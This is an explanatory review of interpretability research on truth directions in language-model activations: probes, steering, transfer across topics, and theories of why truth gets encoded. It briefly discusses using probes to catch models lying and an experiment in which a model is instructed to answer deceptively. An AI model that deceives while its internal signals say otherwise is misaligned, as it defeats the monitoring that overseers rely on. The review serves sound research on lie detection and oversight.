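# Can truthfulness be separated from topic inside a language model's representations?

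## What would it mean for a model to represent truth apart from topic?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "The city of Paris is in", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "France". The model computes this prediction through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Since 2022 researchers have found that the numbers inside those layers differ in a regular way between true sentences and false ones. A simple classifier can often distinguish true sentences from false ones using only these numbers.

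If a model carries a signal for truth, engineers might monitor it to catch the model lying, or alter it to make the model's answers more truthful. Both uses require a signal that tracks truth rather than topic. A classifier trained on sentences about cities may have learned something specific to cities, in which case it will fail on chemistry or law. Truth is *disentangled* from topic when one can read the truth signal without relying on the topic, and change it without affecting the topic. Researchers disagree about how far real models meet that standard.

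### Activations, directions and probes

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then brings in information from earlier tokens and passes the result through a small neural network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. An *activation* is the value of that total for one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model often used in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of a sentence because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token has received information from the whole sentence.

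An activation h is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction w in that space is another such list, and the score of h along w is the dot product w·h, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A *linear probe* is a direction plus a cut-off score. When the probe separates true statements from false ones, w is a *truth direction*. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

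There are two common ways to find w. The difference of means takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

Logistic regression instead turns the score into a probability,

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activation first and drop b, so that the direction alone does the work.

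Most papers grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value of 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards, so flipping the sign of its scores would make it perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore warns that an AUROC below 0.5 does not by itself show that the model no longer represents truth.

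Researchers compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their directions, (u·v) / (|u||v|). It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so even 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce.

*Steering* uses a direction w to change the model rather than to read it. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + a·w, where a sets the strength of the change, and looks at what the model writes.

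### The first truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work on questions people cannot answer, so they did without labels altogether. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on logic. Take a question such as "Is 22+59=237?" and write it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. The texts also differ in their last word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

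[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, which the right-hand term penalises. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on the same model's activations held steady. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may have a representation of truth independent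 of the task. But other features can satisfy the same formula, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the one CCS finds may not be knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements, labeled true or false, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the false statements by giving one item another's property ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% using representations from BERT, an older and smaller model, so surface wording probably does not explain the result. *Are the Hidden States Hiding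 Something?* (2025) later reproduced the overall pattern.

Accuracy varied widely by topic around these averages. For Llama-2-7b, the classifier got 92% of statements about cities right but only 69% of those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell guessed that the models had read more about cities than about elements. This is plausible, but the same gap could appear if the classifier relied partly on patterns that statements about cities happen to share with the training topics. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it doesn't yield a single truth direction. It also later failed on sentences containing "not".

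### Four meanings of "truthfulness"

In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a model places the town of Tiztoutine "in the republic of Niger", but the town is in Morocco. This one error is enough to distinguish four things that researchers call truthfulness.

**The truth of a statement** depends only on the statement and the world. The sentence about Tiztoutine is false whoever writes it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies truth in this sense and distinguishes it from other senses. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the reply is false even though it follows the user's instruction.

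**The model's belief** is whether the model itself represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein would attribute belief to a model only if it internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine what it writes. They propose four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a behavioural stand-in, the *default belief*, which is the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper tests for this by sampling five answers to the same question.

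**The correctness of the model's own answer** is a third matter, because a model can hold the right information and still write the wrong thing. Azaria and Mitchell suggest how this happens with Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. Once the model has written "the republic of", it cannot finish with Morocco, which is a kingdom. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, which also found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating an incorrect one.

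**Honesty** is saying what one believes. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divide untruthful output into capability failures, where the model's belief is wrong, and dishonesty, where the output differs from the belief. A model that has learned that Tiztoutine is in Niger and says so is honest but mistaken. Their definition is broader than the usual meaning of lying, because it would count a model as lying even if it represented Tiztoutine as being in Morocco and produced "Niger" by accident while generating text word by word.

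When a model states simple, well-known facts under no pressure, all four coincide. Most training data for truth probes is of this kind. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements their models were very likely to understand, so that gaps in knowledge would not confound the results. A probe with a perfect score on such data could therefore be tracking any of the four, and only cases where they differ can show which.

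### A two-dimensional example

The same problem arises with topic. Suppose each activation had just two numbers, one for topic (+3 for cities, −3 for animals) and one for truth (+1 for true, −1 for false). The topic numbers are larger because sentences usually differ more in subject than in truth value. Suppose also that every true statement in the training set happens to be about a city and every false one about an animal.

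The average true activation is (3, 1) and the average false one is (−3, −1), so the difference of means is w = (6, 2). Logistic regression finds the same direction. These are the scores:

| Statement | Activation | In the training data? | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, city | (3, 1) | yes | 20 |
| False, animal | (−3, −1) | yes | −20 |
| False, city | (3, −1) | no | 16 |
| True, animal | (−3, 1) | no | −16 |

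The probe is perfect on the training data. On false city statements and true animal statements, it ranks every false statement above every true one, for an AUROC of 0. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, the AUROC is 0.75, which could be mistaken for the score of a decent but noisy truth probe. The probe does capture some truth, since among city statements alone it scores the true ones above the false ones. But its cosine with the pure truth direction (0, 1) is only 0.32, so it mostly detects topic.

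Topic here is a *confounder*, a property that correlates with truth in the training data and that a probe can therefore learn in its place. Balancing the data removes this correlation. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the difference of means becomes (0, 2), which lies entirely along the truth axis. Partial balancing may not be enough. If 80% of the true statements concern cities and 80% of the false ones concern animals, the difference of means is (3.6, 2), and a probe using it still misclassifies true animal statements. Logistic regression does better because the few counterexamples force its direction towards (0, 1).

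### Three tests of disentanglement

The example suggests three ways to check a real model, where nobody knows in advance which direction is which.

In a **decoding** test, a researcher trains a probe on one *domain*, such as city locations, and applies it unchanged to another, such as arithmetic. The probe's *transfer* is how well it performs on the second domain. High accuracy on new sentences from the training domain means little, as the table shows.

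A **geometry** test compares the directions that probes learn on different topics. If truth probes trained separately on cities, animals and arithmetic have high cosine similarity, the model plausibly uses one truth direction for all three.

Testing for **causation** requires steering, which means moving activations along the direction. This should change whether the model treats a statement as true, or whether it answers truthfully, without changing the topic. In the example, adding (6, 2) to a false statement about an animal gives (3, 1), a true statement about a city, so the topic changes along with the truth value.

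Other researchers make similar distinctions. Zou and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as evidence of correlation only, and ask for experiments that stimulate or suppress the representation before making causal claims. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, separates weak decodability (the probe works on data like its training data), strong decodability (it still works when the inputs change) and steerability.

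Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, decoding can succeed when the geometry test fails. If a model encoded truth in two coordinates at once, a probe using only the first and a probe using only the second would both be perfect on every topic, but the cosine between them would be 0. A probe can also be closely aligned with truth and still decode it badly. If the first coordinate is topic and the second is truth, the direction (0.1, 1) has a cosine of 0.995 with the pure truth direction. But if topic ranged from −20 to +20, it would shift the probe's score by up to 2 points either way, while truth contributes only 1, so the probe would misrank many statements.

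The gap between decoding and causation matters most in practice. The best direction for reading truth can differ from the best direction for changing it, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose a true statement now adds (1, 1) and a false one subtracts it, while topic still adds or subtracts (3, 0) and topics are balanced. The first coordinate now mixes truth with topic, but the second holds truth alone, so logistic regression finds (0, 1) and reads truth perfectly. Steering along (0, 1), however, also changes the topic. A false city statement sits at (2, −1), and adding (0, 2) moves it to (2, 1), which is a true statement whose topic has moved a third of the way from cities towards animals. Adding the difference of means, (2, 2), instead moves it to (4, 1), the position of a true city statement, but that direction has an AUROC of only 0.75 as a probe.

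Marks and Tegmark described this weakness of logistic regression and found signs of it in practice. They trained probes on statements about cities, then used them to try to make models treat false Spanish–English translations as true. They scored the effect on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.58).

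Newer models still show a gap between detecting truthfulness and steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions running from a probe that corrects for scatter within each class to the plain difference of means, and tested it on three models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of means, when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

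Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the model's activations into thousands of learned features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped 13–27% of the True/False answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%.

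*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer models to the right output on various tasks even when the logit lens cannot recover that output at any layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to its intermediate activations. It is a cruder tool than a trained probe, so the result shows only that one way of reading activations missed information that steering could use.

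A test of causation also needs a demanding measure of success. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted features, the model's answer changed from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" on only 4, and its answers became no more accurate. The features controlled which word the model produced, but this doesn't show that they controlled whether it told the truth. Effects on content are even harder to check. Sadeghi and Becker hold the disturbance to neutral sentences constant, which many steering experiments don't do, but they caution that the disturbance on the task itself may still differ.

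## Why would a model trained to predict text encode truth at all?

A language model is trained only to predict the next token. Its training text isn't labeled as true or false, and much of it contains errors. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat.

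They checked this with MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles with a factuality label on every event. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "false". Among pairs of events from the same article, both were "false" in 0.09%, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reported that a summit did not take place, the summit would be labelled "false", so clustering of these labels doesn't show that errors cluster.

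### How a one-layer model detects a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a small artificial world in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An illustration would be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random. The two kinds of example do not differ in style or source.

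A model that works out from "France Paris" that the example is true can predict "Tokyo" with confidence. When there are many possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the average prediction loss on the last token by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain is 1 bit when half the examples are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the simplest version of the model, every number in the activation has a known meaning. Each word has one slot for its appearance as an input and another for how strongly the model predicts it next. Each position in the sequence also has a slot. *Attention*, the step that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, takes a plain average over the tokens so far. Before the averaging, a learned matrix turns each token into additions and subtractions. Training produced this pattern:

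- A subject adds to the prediction slot of its correct attribute, which is the stored fact, and subtracts from its own input slot.
- An attribute subtracts from its own prediction slot and adds to the input slot of the subject it belongs to.

If all these changes have size 1, the totals are:

| Slot | "France Paris" | "France Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| France, as input | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Italy, as input | 0 | +1 |
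| Paris, as prediction | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 |
| Rome, as prediction | 0 | −1 |

A true pair cancels out, while a false pair leaves four non-zero entries. Averaging over two tokens halves these to ±½. The activation at the attribute also has a 1 for the token and a 1 for its position, so its length is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the true pair and √3 ≈ 1.73 for the false one.

A linear probe can't yet use this difference. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no weighted sum can score both true pairs above both false ones. The next step, layer normalisation, divides each activation by its length. The position slot then holds 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one, so a cut-off of 0.64 separates them. The same cut-off works for every country because the position slot contains no information about the subject. When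 the changes differ in size, the cancellation is only partial, but Ravfogel and colleagues proved that false pairs still give longer activations.

The model uses the same difference to adjust its confidence. After "France Paris Japan", the prediction of "Paris" has cancelled out, leaving "Tokyo" as the strongest prediction, and dividing by a small length increases its lead. After "France Rome Japan", "Paris" and "Tokyo" tie, and dividing by a larger length flattens the prediction. A flatter prediction is better here because the next attribute will be random.

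### Facts first, truth later

The comparison needs stored facts, so the model should memorise facts before it learns to separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by training all of a one-layer model, including its attention and word representations, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches it completed over 99% of true examples correctly, but it was just as confident after a false pair. A linear probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. The separation still emerged when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were, apparently because the model then learned to ignore the first pair.

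Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same phases on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

Two checks in pretrained models gave more mixed results. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a statement about the language someone speaks was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering with the difference of means at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but this test used only one relation, so it doesn't show that a false statement about geography would lower the model's confidence about, say, chemistry.

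For the other check, Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They measured how often it completed facts correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding sentences were true:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
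| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the two phases overlap, perhaps because real training data keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Tracking truth may therefore help real models predict text too, even if layer normalisation is not how they do it. Attention does seem to matter. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied 14 models and found that, at the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more to the signal than the small neural network that follows it.

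### Learning who tells the truth

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed an explanation based on who writes the text. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from a passage whether its author belongs to that group, and continue the passage accordingly.

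Their main evidence came from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on ordinary trivia lowered it to 24%.

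The fine-tuning result is less impressive than it looks. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have improved partly by learning to say "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, its truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Their arithmetic experiment tests the idea more directly. They trained small models on equations from four invented authors, who used either the true or the false meaning of each operator. In one version, two authors were mostly right about all operators and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each author was right about a different set of operators. Probes trained on half the operators worked better on the other half in the first version than in the second, and their results varied less. So a truth signal that works across topics may depend on training data in which the same sources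 are reliable on many topics.

Models learn to favour some styles. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on invented biographies that contradicted one another. The model preferred claims written in newspaper style to conflicting ones written in novel style in 64% of comparisons, and correctly spelled claims to misspelled ones in 60%. It also learned to prefer made-up newspapers whose claims matched the rest of the training data. Models may therefore favour formal style because they track which texts agree with others.

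### Does the signal depend on style or on stored facts?

The two accounts overlap, and Ravfogel and colleagues present theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. They differ when style doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, such as when two sentences differ by a single name. In that case, a signal based only on style should disappear, while one based on comparison with stored facts should survive, but only for facts the model has learned. The persona account also predicts that the signal will match what the apparent speaker would believe, even when the speaker is wrong.

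Results on closely matched sentences suggest that probes detect stored facts rather than wording alone. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending with "United States Marine Corps". A linear probe on Qwen3.6-27B, trained with a million labels, reached an AUROC of 0.96. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes transfer from statements about cities to negated statements about translations. Wording alone doesn't explain this transfer, because a classifier based on word patterns scores 50% where the probes score 96% and 99%, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).

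Other results are easier to explain with personas. Joshi and colleagues' probe worked before there was an answer to compare with a stored fact, although a false assumption in the question might have triggered a similar comparison. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that representations of factuality can also shift as a conversation changes the model's role. Real models probably use both stored facts and cues about the source, and a probe trained on ordinary text could pick up either.

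### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related division when they studied whether models' own answers were correct. They trained probes on 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets, and then tested where the probes' information came from.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and answers "Columbia". Luo and colleagues blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe read. This flipped the probe's prediction for some answers, which they called question-anchored. They called the rest answer-anchored.

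Because the verdict defines the groups, a difference between them under blocking proves little. The flipped cases may just have been borderline. But blocking randomly chosen question words had a much smaller effect that was similar in both groups, which counts against that explanation.

Luo and colleagues ran two further tests on the same groups. In the first, token patching, they took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the key words with those from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's classification changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for the others. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored answers but barely changed for the others.

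The question-anchored signal resembles the comparison in Ravfogel and colleagues' model, where information about the subject must reach the attribute. Like that comparison, it seems to need stored knowledge, since question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about better-known people and things. The answer-anchored signal was more common for obscure facts. Its source is unclear, but it could reflect signs of uncertainty in how the model phrased its answer, or a tendency for certain kinds of answer to be wrong. In the second case, the probe would depend on content.

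A single probe seems to combine the two signals imperfectly. Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group and weighted the probes' outputs by a classifier's estimate of which group an answer belonged to. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts, and from 0.70 to 0.75 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

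### Why should different relations share a direction?

Ravfogel and colleagues' model treats the attribute that most often accompanies a subject as the true one and draws false attributes at random, but real falsehoods are often systematic. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on maths problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. When errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%. Krestnikov measured predictions rather than activations, but the result suggests that a model could represent a widespread, consistent misconception in the same way as a truth.

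The larger gap is that these experiments don't test whether truth is encoded the same way across topics. The artificial world has only one relation, and Ravfogel and colleagues also trained their CounterFact models on one relation at a time. In real text, a model has to link "France" both to Paris as its capital and to the euro as its currency. If writers who get capitals wrong also tend to get currencies wrong, a model can predict text better by carrying information about truth from one relation to the other. But later layers could still read that information from a different direction for each relation. In the one-layer model, a shared direction arises automatically because the length of an activation doesn't depend on which fact failed to match. Pythia showed no sign of that mechanism, so the theory gives little reason to expect a single direction in real models.

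Experiments show that one direction can still work across many relations. Wu and Wei's statements span 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties, and their probe scores all the statements with one weighted sum. However, they used up to a million labels to fit that sum, and a direction fitted to many relations at once may not match the one a model would use for any single relation.

Vicidomini tested the main axis along which the activations of matched true and false sentences differ, which can be found with much less help from labels. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this axis had an AUROC of 0.94 on well-known facts, compared with 0.99 for logistic regression. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, it fell to 0.64, while logistic regression reached 0.84. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction varies with the material. But logistic regression also uses a single direction, so the gap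 shows only that the main axis is a poor choice for mixed material. General and topic-specific directions may well coexist, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues.

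## Does a truth probe trained on one subject work on others?

A truth probe trained on one subject often works on another, provided that both consist of short statements of well-known facts and the model is reasonably capable. Probes do worse on a different kind of task, on statements the model must count or calculate to judge, and on oddly worded statements. Papers that seem to disagree about transfer have often changed different things between training and testing.

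### From number comparisons to Spanish translations

Marks and Tegmark designed their 2023 study around this question. They wrote small datasets, each with one topic and one sentence pattern. Statements within a dataset differed in little besides truth, but the datasets differed greatly from one another. One contains statements about which countries large cities are in. Another contains translations of Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false; it means "chair"). Two more contain comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, written as words. One of these uses "larger", as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other uses "smaller".

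To make the false statements, they paired each city with a wrong country drawn at random, choosing each country as often as it appeared in the true statements. A statement ending in "China" was therefore no more likely to be true than one ending in "Poland", so a probe couldn't score well just by learning which countries are usually right.

They trained each probe on one or two of these datasets and tested it, unchanged, on the others. They also tested it on three messier collections from earlier work, which covered companies, facts from CounterFact, and miscellaneous claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled.

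In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, difference-of-means, logistic regression and CCS probes trained on both kinds of number comparison all classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Transfer was weaker in LLaMA-2-7B. When Marks and Tegmark plotted that model's activations for number comparisons, the statements clustered by the words they contained, such as "eighty", rather than by truth.

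Training on both "larger" and "smaller" statements mattered. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a difference-of-means probe trained only on "larger" statements classified just 7% of "smaller" statements correctly in LLaMA-2-13B, and 55% in LLaMA-2-70B, which is little better than guessing.

Marks and Tegmark attribute such failures to the model also representing a feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. Suppose the model represents both whether the first number is larger and whether the statement is true. These always agree in "larger" statements and always disagree in "smaller" ones. If the size comparison moves the activation three times as far as truth does, the numbers match the earlier example with cities and animals, with size in place of topic. The difference of means is again (6, 2). The probe then scores true "smaller" statements −16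 and false ones 16, so it gets them all wrong.

If the two features are equally strong, the probe gives every "smaller" statement a score of 0 and performs at chance. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the size comparison and leaves (0, 2), the truth axis. The scores of 7% and 55% look much like these two cases. Marks and Tegmark's plots only partly fit this account. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets, as expected. In the 70B model they separate in the same direction, which would suggest better transfer than 55%.

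A direction that classifies statements on a new subject more accurately is not always better at changing whether the model treats them as true. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the mean activations for true and false "larger" statements and added it to the activations for false Spanish translations. The model then treated the translations as true with a score of 0.71, where 1 is complete success. A direction computed from both "larger" and "smaller" statements scored only 0.26, even though probes trained on both classified the translations more accurately. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions did about equally well (0.67 and 0.66). Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

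### What a wording baseline rules out

If a statement's wording predicts whether it is true, a probe can score well without using anything the model learned in training. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how well wording alone predicts truth by training ordinary text classifiers on the same statements. These classifiers use only the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each statement, and they have no earlier training. The *floor* is the accuracy of the classifier that does best on held-out training data.

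Within a single dataset, the floor is usually close to 50% (46% for cities, 53% for both companies and CounterFact), but it is 97–99% for number comparisons. A classifier can solve these by giving each number word a weight that increases with the number when the word comes first and decreases when the word follows "than". A perfect score from a probe trained and tested on number comparisons is therefore not evidence that the model represents whether they are true.

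Transfer is a better test, because cues from one dataset rarely help with another. When the text classifier learned from number comparisons and then faced Spanish translations, it scored 49%. The probes on both larger models scored 97%. As a share of the room above the floor, that is

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

This rules out the possibility that the probes had only learned number words or stock phrases. It rules out little else. Number comparisons and translations share almost no wording, so any classifier without prior knowledge that was trained on one would have to guess on the other. The probes could still be detecting something else that the model computes, such as how predictable a word is in its context.

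To test whether predictability explains this transfer, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on ordinary text whose last word was either the model's top prediction or its hundredth. These probes also did well on the Spanish translations, where true statements are usually more predictable than false ones, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less predictable, such as negated statements. Truth probes trained on suitable data do well on those datasets, so predictability can't explain all of their transfer.

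The floor also helps to interpret the bad results. For a probe trained on "larger" statements and tested on "smaller" ones, the floor is 0% because every cue reverses, and the 13B model's 7% is just above it. A probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities classified 75% of negated ones correctly in LLaMA-2-13B but 37% in LLaMA-2-70B, compared with a floor of 35%. A bigger model does not guarantee better transfer when the training data contains a confounder.

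### From simple facts to exam questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked which models have a truth direction that could transfer at all. They used statements on six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish words. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same methods scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal came from the model's training and not from the probes.

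They then trained probes on each topic's affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in LLaMA-2-7B, on four in both LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, a success means only that the probe did better than chance. The four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, which suggests that the failures depended more on the model than on the method.

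At LLaMA-2-7B's best layer, true and false statements formed distinct groups for Spanish translations but hardly separated for the other five topics. In a model like this, a probe trained on one subject may rely on a signal that is barely present for another.

Bao and colleagues trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on question answering. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and paired each question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model itself. The probes transferred to both datasets and generally did better when the prompt began with a few worked examples. Giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference on MMLU, so the probes apparently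 responded to the last answer rather than to how reliable the prompt was overall.

The probes also transferred to tasks where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt, including judging whether a summary fits a news article. This is notable because the training statements were true or false about the world, whereas a summary can be faithful to an article that is itself wrong.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on MMLU questions, but these generally did worse on other MMLU questions than the probes trained on simple facts. One possible reason is that the model can't distinguish the right option from the wrong one in many of the questions. In those cases, the probe can't learn anything about truth from the labels and may learn something irrelevant instead. Easy statements give cleaner labels, which may matter more than training on the same subject.

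The practical gain was modest, however. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the sampled answers were correct. Bao and colleagues kept only the answers that the probe rated more likely true than false. This left 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that the probe discarded about 7% of the correct answers and just over a third of the wrong ones.

### Probes trained on a single benchmark

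Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Many earlier papers had used the same dataset. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a logistic regression probe classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, ranging from 46.5% to 62.3%. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on the same eight datasets.

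They then gathered 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, such as answering questions, classifying news by topic, detecting paraphrases and turning tables into text. They set aside three tasks for testing: short factual questions, summarising articles, and choosing how a story or sentence continues. These tasks include the eight datasets from the earlier test. The table shows average accuracy on these datasets for probes trained on different data.

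| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from the 14 other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Varied training data helped a great deal, but 800 examples from each dataset gave about the same accuracy as ten. Probes also did better on more capable models. When trained only on other tasks, the difference-of-means probe reached 73.9% accuracy on LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 77.1% on Mistral-7B.

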